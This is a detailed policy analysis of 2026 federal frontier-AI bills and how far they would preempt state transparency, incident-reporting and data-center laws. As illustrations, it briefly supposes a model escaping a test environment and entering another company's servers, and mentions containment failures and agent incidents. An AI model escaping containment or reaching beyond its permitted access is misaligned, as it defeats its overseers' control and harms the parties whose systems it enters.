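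Section 5 exempts the assessors' reports from the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records. It does not mention state public-records laws, so a newspaper could ask California's attorney general for the same report. Section 4, which covers incident reports, has no special exemption from the Freedom of Information Act, though that law's ordinary exemption for confidential business information would often apply. A state's exemption for reports filed under its own frontier law may not cover copies of federal reports.

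The Commerce Department has an excuse to withhold these documents if state offices might have to publish them. Congress could remove that excuse by exempting shared reports from state public-records laws and penalizing leaks. Federal laws on chemicals and company ownership set detailed terms for sharing sensitive records, but this bill leaves nearly all such terms to regulation.

### What a state could do with a report

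A state attorney general who has opted in may sue in the state's own right for violations of the federal reporting and assessment duties. The penalty is up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues, and a court can order the developer to comply. The bill does not limit these suits to states whose residents suffered harm, and it does not specify who keeps the penalties.

Before filing, the state must send notice and a copy of the complaint to the US Attorney General. For reporting violations, it must also send them to the Under Secretary. If advance notice is not feasible, the state may send them on the day it files. The US Attorney General can join the case, argue any point and appeal.

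The federal government can also take the case over. If the US Attorney General sues over the same violations after a state has sued, the court must pause the state's claims. They resume only if the federal case ends without a binding decision on the merits. If the federal suit comes first, the bill bars states from suing over the violations it covers for as long as it is pending. (In section 4, the bar cites the wrong subparagraph and, read literally, would never apply. A court would probably treat that as a slip, since section 5 has the correct reference.)

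This arrangement works well if the federal government is busy or indifferent, because states can then act alone. But if an administration wants to protect a company, the Justice Department could file its own suit, pause the states' cases, and settle for a small penalty in a judgment that binds everyone. A drafter could have the pause end after a year without trial, or require a judge to hear the affected states before approving a settlement.

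A state could also use a report as a lead or as evidence under its general laws. If a developer told the Commerce Department in March that its model had escaped control, then told customers in April that it had not, the state's attorney general could bring an ordinary deception case. The bill does not forbid this, though regulations on the opt-in might restrict how states use what they receive.

The reports may contain too little to support such a case. The bill requires only the date, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use, unless the Under Secretary adds more by regulation. As the Canary Institute points out, the bill gives the federal office no subpoena power to obtain more. A state attorney general's existing power to demand documents under consumer law could fill part of that gap, and the bill should protect that power because it preserves states' authority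 over general laws. But a state could not order a model shut down under the bill. Only the Secretary of Commerce can issue an emergency order, and only the US Attorney General can go to court to enforce one.

### No sunset

The June draft's ban would have expired after three years. The July ban is permanent, and ARI objected that it would restrict the states forever. The federal duties are permanent too, which removes the danger that Congress might renew the ban but let the duties lapse. But the Under Secretary, who writes the minimum requirements for frameworks and reviews them every year, can loosen them without a vote in Congress, and states could not respond by tightening their own. A sunset would at least force Congress to reexamine what the states had received in exchange for the ban.

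ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* accepts preemption if the federal framework is strong and the preemption covers only the functions Congress has chosen to take over. Section 9 is nearly that narrow, apart from its loose wording on incidents. Whether the federal framework is strong enough depends largely on regulations that do not yet exist.

Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, moved from opposition to support. In June it had objected that the draft would stop states from passing even light rules on AI transparency and evaluation. *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*, from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, attributes the change to the narrower preemption clause, which leaves states their authority over child safety, privacy, consumer protection and procurement. Trahan is a sponsor of the bill and has an interest in the endorsement,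 but the group's policy counsel, Nicholas Garcia, did call the bill the best proposal so far. The July text would still stop states from adding transparency and evaluation rules on catastrophic risk, but unlike the earlier draft, it would impose similar federal duties on developers, at least once those duties took effect.

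## The federal bills of autumn 2026

The July text of the FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers on transparency, audits and incident reports. By early December Trahan had replaced that restriction with minimum federal requirements. Two newer proposals took the same approach: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. None of the three would preempt stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

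Two drafts from the same months kept preemption. Senate negotiators worked on a bill that would override state AI laws, and the AI company Anthropic circulated a draft that would displace the frontier-AI laws of California, New York and Illinois.

### Three proposals with a floor

All three floor proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They differ mainly in how much the government would decide for itself.

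Trahan's updated FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the bills. It sets no binding federal safety standards and leaves testing to independent verification organizations. Her office published a section-by-section summary on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. In July the sponsors had defended their ceiling by saying that it "matches preemption to the governance functions the Act occupies" (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). Under a floor, by contrast, a federal duty and a stricter state duty on the same subject both apply.

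The MONITOR Act, which Schiff introduced on 3 December as part of what his release calls a major AI safety package, would require developers to get a federal license before releasing an advanced model. Independent organizations would again do the testing.

The SAFE draft goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before any deployment, even internal. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gain capabilities and require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months.

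That delay does less damage if the federal law sets only a floor. The July bill could have ended state duties months before the federal ones began. If Congress enacted the SAFE draft on 1 July 2027, most federal duties would start around 1 January 2029. California's framework and incident duties would apply throughout, and the Illinois audit would begin in 2028 as planned.

### What makes a state law "stronger"

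Jacobs describes the SAFE draft as "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy, a Utah Republican, adds that it leaves room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. Neither the announcement nor the comparison by Hashim and colleagues includes a test for whether a state law is stronger or weaker. Such a test is important because few state laws are stronger or weaker in every respect.

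Suppose, for example, that the federal act requires incident reports within 72 hours, whether or not anyone is hurt. California's SB 53 would then be weaker on timing, because it allows 15 days, and on coverage, because it excludes most thefts and escapes that injure nobody. But SB 53 sends reports to an emergency office that can warn hospitals, while the federal act would send them to the Commerce Department. A judge comparing the two laws as a whole would have to weigh faster reporting against the ability to warn hospitals. If the judge instead compared them provision by provision, the court might strike only the 15-day deadline, and it would then be unclear whether the developer owed California a report within 72 hours, at some other time or not at all.

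Congress can avoid comparing the strength of state and federal reporting duties. A weak state duty does not weaken a strong federal one, because a developer that reports to California after two weeks must still report to the federal government within three days. The act could therefore preempt a state reporting duty, weak or strong, only when a developer cannot comply with both it and the federal duty.

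If Congress keeps the word "stronger", it should also say who applies it. By default judges do, one lawsuit at a time, and here they are a slower but safer choice than a federal agency. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999, which covers financial privacy, has an agency determine whether a state law gives people greater protection. For AI, the obvious agency is the Commerce Department, which President Trump ordered in 2025 to list "onerous" state AI laws. An official who disliked a state's publication rule could find that it weakened security and so was not stronger.

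Courts can also find conflict preemption despite a floor clause. The Clean Water Act lets states set stricter pollution limits than the federal ones. Yet in *International Paper v. Ouellette* (1987), the Supreme Court held that Vermont landowners could not use Vermont nuisance law to sue a New York paper mill across Lake Champlain, because applying Vermont law to a mill in another state would disrupt the federal permit system. They could still sue under New York law.

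The MONITOR Act would probably attract the most arguments of this kind because it relies on licenses. A developer with federal approval to release a model could claim that a state order keeping it off the market obstructs the licensing system. The updated FRONTIER Act sets no federal safety standards, so a developer would have less to cite. Under the SAFE draft, a company facing both federal and state limits on capability growth could obey both by following the lower one. It might still argue, as Honda did in *Geier*, that the federal regulator had chosen its limit deliberately and that a stricter state limit would interfere with that choice.

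Congress can narrow this risk with careful wording. The federal drug statute displaces a state law only if there is a "positive conflict" and the two laws "cannot consistently stand together". Courts have disagreed about whether those words rule out preempting state laws for obstructing federal goals. Plainer language would be better, such as "This Act preempts a State requirement only if a developer cannot comply with both."

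### A public notice about a confidential report

The hardest case for a federal floor is a state law that requires public disclosure of something federal law keeps confidential. Suppose a developer reports to the Commerce Department that its model escaped a test environment and entered another company's servers. The federal act requires the department to keep the report secret, but a state law requires the developer to post a notice of the escape on its website within ten days.

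The state law gives the public more information, but it may not be stronger, because a notice that describes how the model got out could help someone repeat the attack.

If the act's secrecy rule binds only the department, the developer can obey both laws by filing its report and posting its notice. If the act also forbids the developer to reveal the incident, the developer cannot comply with both, and the state law is preempted.

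Where secrecy binds only the department, the developer can still argue that the state's demand for information obstructs Congress's purpose. It would say that Congress promised confidentiality so that companies would report early and candidly, and that a company that expects publicity will be slower to classify an event as an incident. The state can reasonably reply that Congress did not rely on goodwill, since the federal report is compulsory and carries penalties, and that the state is asking for the facts rather than for a copy of the federal form. The state would probably win, given the Supreme Court's recent preference for text over purpose, but a statute should not leave the point to a lawsuit that could last years.

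There is a useful model in the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002. It protects security information that companies voluntarily give the federal government, but it does not stop a state from obtaining the same information independently. An AI act could use the same distinction:

"The confidentiality of a report under this Act does not limit a State's power to require a developer to disclose the same facts, except facts that the Secretary has ordered the developer in writing to withhold, for no more than 90 days, because they would expose an unrepaired vulnerability."

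The developer in the example would then post a notice of the escape on time and add the technical details once it had fixed the flaw. The 90-day limit stops a Secretary from using the exception to hide an embarrassing incident indefinitely. Some flaws take longer than 90 days to fix, so the Secretary might need the power to renew the order with stated reasons.

### Two drafts that kept the ceiling

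The Senate draft came from Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. It would create a duty of care requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays a Reuters report of 11 September. The government could block the release of certain models, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. At the time of the Reuters report, the negotiators had not published the text and still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

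State law normally governs negligence suits, which are based on a duty of care. A bill that creates a federal duty of care and overrides state AI laws therefore has to specify whether an injured person can still sue, and under which law. Otherwise, a company could argue that the federal duty replaced the state one and that only the government may enforce it.

In *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, Gold (2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce an AI safety bill as early as the following week. Hashim and colleagues counted three serious frontier bills by 4 December, and the negotiators' draft was not among them.

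Politico published a leaked copy of Anthropic's draft on 16 October. The fullest account of its state-law clause comes from a critic, Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. The clause mostly resembled the one in the July FRONTIER Act. It would preempt laws meant to govern "frontier AI", including SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, and exempt child safety and some other subjects. Unlike the July bill, it would also bar state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

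The rest of the draft makes that addition more serious. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. The department could never define what makes a model safe or set standards for the evaluators, who could certify themselves. States could not fill these gaps, so only a new act of Congress could raise the standard. Nat Purser of AVERI, which supported the July bill, objected that a law preempting many state safety laws should at least create federal rules that can change over time.

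This criticism is persuasive. There is a reasonable case for requiring a judge's approval before the government stops a company's main product, especially if the company fears a hostile administration. That case supports limiting federal power, but not taking the same power away from the states. Hashim does say the draft's provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research are better than the July bill's. After the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

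### The case for a floor

Five days after the Reuters report, 20 organizations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders, asking Congress for binding safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent evaluations, and a strong federal minimum that states could add to. Their letter, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published, cites the summer's incidents with AI agents and several whistleblower accounts. They argue that Congress "should not eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards".

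The signatories are a fairly broad group, including Consumer Reports, the Institute for Family Studies, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who sponsored the RAISE Act and so has an interest in protecting it. Public Knowledge also signed, though in July it had backed a bill with a federal ceiling. The Tech Oversight Project, another signatory, had objected to the June draft in similar terms. Its director, Sacha Haworth, told the Washington Examiner that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

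The letter has one paragraph on the floor and gives no example of a state rule that worked better than a federal one. A stronger argument for a floor is that nobody yet knows which reporting duties produce useful information about frontier models. SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face hack because of its injury condition, and within months California had recommendations for fixing it. Under a ceiling, a similar mistake in the federal definition would apply everywhere until Congress or the regulator corrected it. A floor would also keep state duties in force if a federal office opened late, lacked money or loosened its rules.

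Congress takes a smaller risk by leaving state laws in place, but that does not mean the laws are good. The size of the benefit depends on whether states use the power. Three have so far, and their laws are nearly identical.

### Duplicate filings, leaks and one state's rules

Supporters of a single national standard reply that a federal floor would leave the patchwork of state laws in place. The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* attributes the same argument to backers of the June draft. Scott Peters, a California Democrat who cosponsored the July bill, praised its "clear, uniform transparency, and safety standards" in a release from Congressman Jay Obernolte's office.

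The practical complaint about reporting is duplicate filing, since a developer could owe an incident report to the Commerce Department and to four state offices. A savings clause makes this slightly worse because it is meant to preserve the state duties. A common form would solve most of the problem. Investment advisers already file Form ADV through a single electronic system that serves both federal and state regulators, with a separate part for questions that only states ask. An AI incident form could work the same way, with the shared facts first and any state questions at the end.

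The form would not remove differences in what counts as an incident. A developer would still have to check whether an event reportable in Illinois is also reportable in New York. The cautious solution is to file everywhere whenever any one definition applies, which takes little work for a one-page report. A quarterly summary of risks from internal models takes more work, so the states should accept the federal version if it contains the same information.

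Leaks are a more serious problem, and neither a savings clause nor a common form prevents them. A shared filing system might reduce the number of copies, but it would also be a more attractive target because it would hold every developer's reports. How much a leak matters depends on the document. Congress could let states freely demand incident reports that give a date and a short description, since these would be of little use to a thief. A full account of how a company guards its model weights would be very useful to a thief, and a developer should never have to send one to 50 offices. Congress could let states read these accounts only inside a secure federal system, with penalties for anyone who discloses them.

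The objection that one state can set national policy is the strongest of the three, but like the patchwork argument, it applies mainly to limits on training. If California enacted the cap on recursive self-improvement from its November recommendations, the cap would in practice limit what people in Texas could buy, even though they don't vote for California's legislature. A state reporting rule also has national effects, since anyone can read a framework once a company has posted it, but the rule doesn't stop the company from building or selling anything.

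A savings clause can answer this objection if it covers only state duties to publish, report, register or audit. Congress could then decide separately whether states may limit training or order a model shut down. Congress should preempt state limits on training only where a federal regulator has the power and the duty to set its own, as CAISI might under the SAFE draft. This would avoid the gap that the 2025 moratorium would have left.

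### Duties A to C under one floor clause

Suppose Congress enacts a law that requires a public safety framework and confidential incident reports within 72 hours, but no register of training runs or clusters. Its state-law section reads:

"This Act preempts a State requirement to publish, report or register information only to the extent that a developer cannot comply with both that requirement and this Act. This Act requires a developer to keep confidential only those facts that the Secretary has ordered it to withhold."

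| State duty | Result | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| A. Publish a safety framework | Survives | Publishes one framework that meets the strictest rule on each topic |
| B. Report incidents to a state office | Survives, including California's slower deadline | Files with the Commerce Department and the states, on a common form if one exists |
| C. Register training runs and clusters | Survives, and other states may create registers | Registers with the state, leaving out any fact under a federal withholding order |

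Duty A could still face a preemption challenge if the federal office approves frameworks and forbids changes without its permission. If a state then required a new section, a developer could argue, as the defendants successfully did in *PLIVA*, that it cannot make the change on its own. Congress can prevent that with another sentence: "A developer may add to an approved framework without prior approval."

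For duty B, the clause keeps a filing that a test of strength might have removed. California's emergency office would get its report up to 12 days after the federal deadline. A common form would probably bring the two dates together, since a developer that has filled it in has little reason to delay sending California a copy.

Duty C changes the most. Under the June draft, a state could not have created a register of training runs, and under the July bill the outcome would have depended on the register's purpose. Here a state could create one. If a developer's computing cluster also did classified defense work, the Secretary could order the developer to withhold the location, but the state would still receive the rest of the entry. The withholding power would need a time limit and a stated reason, as in the incident example, or the Secretary could use it to empty the register.

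### Prospects in the new Congress

None of these proposals is law, and the current Congress has almost run out of time.

| Proposal | Backers | Stronger state frontier laws | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Obernolte, Trahan and four others from both parties | Displaced on three subjects, if the sponsors' reading is right | In House committees |
| FRONTIER Act, updated | Trahan | Survive | Summary published on 19 November |
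| MONITOR Act | Schiff | Survive | Introduced on 3 December |
| SAFE AI Act | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Survive | Discussion draft published on 2 December |
| Senate negotiators' draft | Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar | Displaced | Under negotiation in September |
| Anthropic's draft | Anthropic | Displaced | Company promised revisions in October |

The SAFE draft is the only one of the three floor proposals with a Republican sponsor. Obernolte led the July version with Trahan and is still talking to her, but he has not joined the new one. He had wanted federal rules and preemption in the same bill, so the removal of the ceiling on state rules may be part of the reason.

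Any bill that Congress has not passed lapses when its term ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors must then reintroduce it. Democrats will then control Congress. Cruz will give up the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, which normally would go to its senior Democrat, Maria Cantwell. The committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) sets out her preference for enforceable federal standards and an independent audit before a company releases a covered model. Democratic chairs can give floor bills hearings and votes, and they can keep a bare ceiling from reaching the full House or Senate.

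Neither party can pass a federal AI law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto by President Trump takes two-thirds of both chambers. In November 2025 Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). His March 2026 framework would preempt state laws and shield developers from lawsuits, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Would Preempt State Laws* (2026), whereas the SAFE draft would expand their liability.

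Jung, of the think tank TechFreedom, wrote in June that preempting state AI laws would take a bipartisan compromise. After January, passing a federal minimum standard will also need one, and Republicans may ask for some preemption in return for their votes. Democrats could most easily agree to preempt state limits on training, where the case for a single national rule is strongest, while keeping the state reporting duties.

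## State rules on data-center siting, electricity and tax

A federal AI reporting law can displace state rules on land, electricity and tax even if Congress didn't intend it to. States and cities decide where the data centers used to train frontier models may be built, how they connect to the grid, what their owners pay for power and water, and whether their computers are exempt from sales tax. A preemption clause that protects developers from "any requirement", or that covers every state law "related to" computing clusters, could preempt all of these rules.

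A computing cluster large enough to require federal reporting will usually be in a building above or close to the state power thresholds. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal covered clusters with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second. Reaching that level takes roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which need about 140 megawatts (MW), including cooling and other equipment. Newer chips need perhaps half as much power for the same peak. New York's construction pause starts at 50 MW, and Texas's law on large electricity users starts at 75 MW.

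### What the states require

Texas regulates data centers as large users of electricity. SB 6, enacted on 20 June 2025, covers customers with a demand of at least 75 megawatts, according to Sidley's *How New Law Transforms Large Load Power Projects in Texas* (2025). These customers must help pay for their grid connection, accept power cuts in an emergency, and tell the utility about similar connection requests they have made elsewhere. In October 2025 the state's grid operator had requests from large users for 205 gigawatts, 70% of it for data centers, up from a total of 56 gigawatts a year earlier.

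Texas's SB 6 is in force, but much of its detail depends on Public Utility Commission rules. Greenberg Traurig's *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update* (2026) describes a draft connection rule with comments due by 17 April 2026, and Perkins Coie's *SB 6 Implementation* lists expected dates for final rules throughout the year. Because SB 6 also applies to cryptocurrency mines and large oil and gas facilities (COMPASS, a University of Texas policy summary, 2025), a federal savings clause for "generally applicable" state laws would probably protect it.

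The same clause might not protect New York's moratorium, which singles out data centers. Governor Kathy Hochul imposed it by signing Executive Order 62 on 14 July 2026. DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026) explains that the state's environmental department must hold applications for discretionary permits for data centers of 50 MW or more until another agency completes a statewide environmental review. ABC News' *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers* (2026) reported a pause of up to a year, but Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) found no fixed deadline in the order. The order exempts local permits, as well as applications that were already complete.

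A rule about buildings can easily raise questions about AI. According to Davis Polk (2026), the New York order covers a facility only if it provides data storage, cloud computing or content delivery around the clock, and exempts facilities used mainly for research. A developer that trains only its own models could argue that it provides none of these services, or that training is research. To decide whether the order applies, the department would have to find out what the computers are used for.

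New York's legislature passed a broader bill, A11560, on 4 June. It comes close to duty D, the duty to report a data center's electricity and water use, because before a public hearing, residents would get a notice of the project's projected use of both. The bill counts any facility with a peak demand of 1 MW as a data center and adds duties at 5 MW and 20 MW. It had not yet reached Governor Hochul on 2 December, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far* (Dalban, 2026).

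A yearly report of actual water use is more useful than a projection made before construction. In October 2025 Governor Newsom vetoed a California bill, AB 93, that would have made data centers report their water use to their suppliers. Some older water laws already require reports of actual use. Minnesota requires anyone who takes more than 10,000 gallons a day from a river, lake or aquifer to hold a permit and report the amount each year. The rule covers a data center with its own well but not one that buys water from the city.

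States also compete for data centers through the tax code. New York exempts internet data center equipment from sales tax. RCBJ's *Governor Hochul Signs Executive Order Imposing One-Year Moratorium On Large Data Centers* reported in July that Hochul was in talks to end the state's data-center tax subsidies. Only the legislature can end them, and its next regular session starts in January 2027. New Jersey has focused on electricity bills. It enacted a separate rate-setting process for data centers in July 2026, according to a news report quoted in readMedia's *Governor Hochul* (2026), an advocacy release.

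More state rules are likely. Data Center Watch counted 14 state legislatures with bills to restrict new data centers (*New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics*, 2026). Maine's legislature approved a moratorium, but the governor vetoed it. Cities and counties have imposed most of the existing restrictions, so a federal savings clause should name local governments as well as states.

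### The executive order's exception

Trump's December 2025 executive order told two advisers to draft a preemption bill that leaves some state AI laws in place, including those relating to "AI compute and data center infrastructure, other than generally applicable permitting reforms."

The second half of that phrase narrows the first. Grammatically, "permitting reforms" describes state laws, but an administration that wants faster permits has no reason to preempt state reforms that speed them up, so the phrase makes more sense as a reference to federal reforms. On that reading, the advisers could not propose a one-year permit deadline for data centers alone, but they could propose that every state decide any large industrial permit within a year, because that rule would also apply to steel mills. The broader rule could end New York's pause.

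The words "AI compute" may protect more than the drafters intended. A state register of computing clusters, which is half of duty C, plainly relates to AI compute, so the exception would arguably cover it even if the state created it for safety reasons. The argument is weaker for a register of training runs, since a run is something a developer does with the infrastructure. The exception limits only what the advisers may recommend, so Congress can ignore it.

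### Zoning for cell towers

Congress wrote a much more detailed carve-out for cell towers. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 preserves state and local authority over "the placement, construction, and modification" of wireless facilities, and then limits it:

- A local government may not discriminate unreasonably between companies that offer equivalent services, or effectively prohibit wireless service.
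- It must decide within a reasonable time and put any refusal in writing, supported by substantial evidence.
- It may not regulate a tower because of the environmental effects of its radio emissions if the tower meets federal emission rules.

These limits have tightened over time. The Federal Communications Commission set presumptive deadlines for local governments to decide applications: 90 days for adding equipment to an existing structure and 150 days for other sites. In *City of Arlington v. FCC* (2013), the Supreme Court upheld the agency's authority to set them, under a doctrine of deference to agencies that the Court abandoned in 2024. In 2012, Congress required local governments to approve certain upgrades. If a carve-out uses open-ended terms such as "reasonable", federal officials therefore have room to narrow it later.

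The rule on emissions is the closest model for AI safety. A town can refuse a tower because it spoils a view, but not because residents fear radiation that federal rules permit. This distinction can be hard to apply because residents can present a fear of radiation as a different concern. In a 2003 dispute over a tower in Carlsbad, California, a federal court gave no weight to residents' concerns about property values because those concerns came from fear of emissions.

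An AI reporting law should not copy the federal rule that bars state and local governments from prohibiting wireless service. A phone network needs towers in nearly every town, so one town's refusal leaves a gap in coverage. A developer can train a model in any state with enough power and sell it everywhere, so the case for overriding one state's refusal to host a data center is much weaker.

### Who regulates a data center's electricity

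The Federal Power Act of 1935 divides electricity regulation between the federal government and the states rather than listing exceptions. Federal regulation extends "only to those matters which are not subject to regulation by the States." The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) regulates interstate transmission and wholesale sales. States keep authority over the terms of retail sales, the siting of power plants, and the mix of generation and transmission within the state, according to Energy Trends Watch's *FERC Issues Order Clarifying Data Center and Large Load Interconnection Procedures*.

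A state can intrude on federal authority over wholesale electricity prices even when its goal is a legitimate state concern. Maryland wanted a new power plant and guaranteed the plant's owner a price different from the wholesale auction price. In *Hughes v. Talen Energy Marketing* (2016), the Supreme Court held that federal law preempted the program because it changed a wholesale price that FERC had approved. Maryland could still encourage new plants in ways that did not change that price.

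Data centers complicate the division between state and federal authority because they buy power at retail, which states regulate, but often connect directly to interstate transmission lines, which FERC regulates. In October 2025 the Energy Secretary directed FERC to consider rules for connecting users of more than 20 MW, which the commission had historically not regulated. State regulators objected. On 18 June 2026 FERC took a narrower approach, ordering the six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify or rewrite their own terms for large users. The order does not cover Texas's main grid because that grid operates almost entirely within the state.

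FERC's June orders cover electricity users of 50 MW or more on high-voltage lines. FERC expressly declined to claim new jurisdiction over these users' connection to the grid, as White & Case's *FERC orders grid operators to promptly revise or justify interconnection rules* explains. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Orders Regional Grid Operators to Justify or Reform Tariff Provisions* (2026), FERC said states would continue to regulate the terms of retail sales, who may make those sales, and the siting and construction of the project.

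FERC took the same position in the autumn. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, had proposed to cut power during shortfalls to large users that did not bring new generation to match their demand. On 9 October FERC rejected most of the plan, partly because it intruded on state jurisdiction (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026) describes the issue as now largely up to the states. On 16 November the grid operators filed new proposals. PJM proposed to study large users and new power plants together in a one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

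The boundary between federal and state authority over electricity could still move. Commissioner David LaCerte said in June that FERC would "not hesitate" to use its full power over transmission if events compelled it to. A carve-out in an AI law should therefore leave the Federal Power Act's division of authority unchanged. If the carve-out gave states all authority over data-center electricity, a state could claim powers over transmission that it has never had.

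The June orders also bring federal electricity law closer to duty D. They direct the owners of transmission lines to require hourly forecasts and real-time readings of demand from large users. They also direct grid operators to post searchable data on large new users and the cost of the upgrades they need. If FERC approves terms like these, federal regulators will collect much of the electricity data covered by duty D without an AI statute, but collecting the water-use data would still depend on the states.

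### Blocking a data center out of fear of AI

If Congress takes over the regulation of catastrophic AI risk, a state might still refuse to permit a data center because its officials fear what the developer will train there. The Supreme Court has considered a similar question in two cases about nuclear power.

*Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), the reactor case, also bears on duty D under a bare ceiling. Two utilities challenged a California law that blocked new reactors until the federal government approved a permanent way to dispose of their high-level waste. The Court held that federal law occupied the field of nuclear safety, so a state could not ban reactors on safety grounds. But California said its concern was economic, because a reactor with nowhere to send its waste might have to shut down and leave customers with the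 cost. The Court accepted that reason, declined to look for the legislature's true motive and upheld the law.

Under the decision, a state law is more likely to survive if legislators describe its aims carefully. Vermont's legislators did not do so when they gave themselves the power to close a nuclear reactor. In *Entergy v. Shumlin* (2013), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that federal law preempted their statute because the record showed that they were worried about radiation. One legislator had suggested finding another word for "safety." The Second Circuit also hears cases from New York.

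*Virginia Uranium v. Warren* (2019) gave states more freedom to regulate. A company wanted to mine a uranium deposit in Virginia, which bans uranium mining. Federal law regulates the safety of milling the ore and storing the waste but leaves mining on private land to the states. The company argued that Virginia had banned mining because it feared the dangers of milling and storage. The Court ruled for Virginia by six votes to three, with no majority opinion. Justice Gorsuch, writing for three of the six, refused to examine the legislature's motives. Justice Ginsburg, writing for the other three, thought the ban could stand because Congress had not regulated mining.

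Chief Justice John Roberts objected in dissent that a state should not be able to control a federally regulated activity by banning an earlier step that federal law does not regulate. The objection is serious because a ban on mining stops milling as effectively as a ban on milling would. But the alternative is to judge laws by what legislators said about them, and courts could then strike down one state's ban while upholding an identical ban in another state.

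Under a federal law that only requires reports, building a data center resembles mining because it comes before the activity that Congress regulates and Congress has left it to the states. The reasoning of all six justices in the majority would therefore probably protect a state's refusal to allow a data center. Even the MONITOR Act would license the release of a model, which is a separate step from building the data center where the developer trained it. The 1983 decision would matter more if Congress required a federal license to operate a large cluster, because a state that blocked a licensed cluster on safety grounds would be second-guessing the federal regulator on the same question.

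Congress could reasonably leave states the power to refuse data centers. If a state refuses them out of fear of AI, developers can build elsewhere, whereas a state cap on training limits what people in other states can buy. If many states refused at once, the country could run short of computing power. Congress could then set permit deadlines, as it did for cell towers, but it should do so in an infrastructure bill, where utilities and towns would know to object.

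### A model carve-out

A reporting act could protect state infrastructure rules with three sentences:

"(1) Nothing in this Act preempts, expressly or by implication, a State or local law on land use, construction, electricity, water, air quality, noise or taxes as applied to a computing facility, or a duty to report a facility's use of land, electricity or water. (2) Paragraph (1) does not protect a duty to disclose the training, capabilities or safety testing of a particular AI model, including a duty attached to a permit, utility service or tax benefit. (3) A State's reasons for adopting a law do not affect the application of this subsection."

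The words "by implication" are meant to prevent the result in *Geier*, where a savings clause failed to stop conflict preemption. Paragraph 1 begins "Nothing in this Act", so it leaves the Federal Power Act's limits on states in place. Paragraph 3 avoids the inquiry into states' motives that arose in the nuclear cases. The table applies the carve-out to a statute with the bare ceiling, which bars "any requirement" on a frontier developer beyond the federal ones.

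| State rule | Bare ceiling, read literally | Ceiling with the carve-out |
|---|---|---|
| Texas's emergency power cuts | End for a developer's own data center | Survive |
| New York's pause on permits | Open to challenge by a developer | Survives |
| Sales-tax exemption for operators that report their electricity use | Probably survives, since an operator can decline it | Survives |
| Duty D: report electricity and water use | Ends for a developer's own data center | Survives |
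| Refusal of a siting permit out of fear of AI | Open to challenge | Survives |
| Siting permit that requires disclosure of training runs | Condition ends | Condition ends |

Under duty D, a state would require every data center above 20 MW to report its monthly electricity use, peak demand and water source, and would then publish the figures. Paragraph 1 expressly protects this duty, whether a frontier developer or a cloud company runs the building. The two data centers on the same road would follow the same rule.

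A developer's best objection to publishing electricity figures is that they reveal secrets. A building that uses about 100 gigawatt-hours in a month draws around 140 MW on average, and a rival who knows the type of chip can estimate how many the building holds. If the federal act kept a cluster's computing power confidential, as the 2024 proposal would have, the developer could argue that the state defeats that confidentiality by publishing the figures. Paragraph 1 rules out this argument, and the loss of secrecy is modest because a monthly total doesn't show which model a developer is training, or whether the chips are being used to train models or to answer users' questions.

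Hourly readings are more sensitive because a sharp change in demand can reveal when a large training run starts or stops. A state that needs them for the grid can let the utility keep them and publish only the monthly totals. Where a building is used for classified work, Congress could add the time-limited withholding order suggested earlier for a federal floor.

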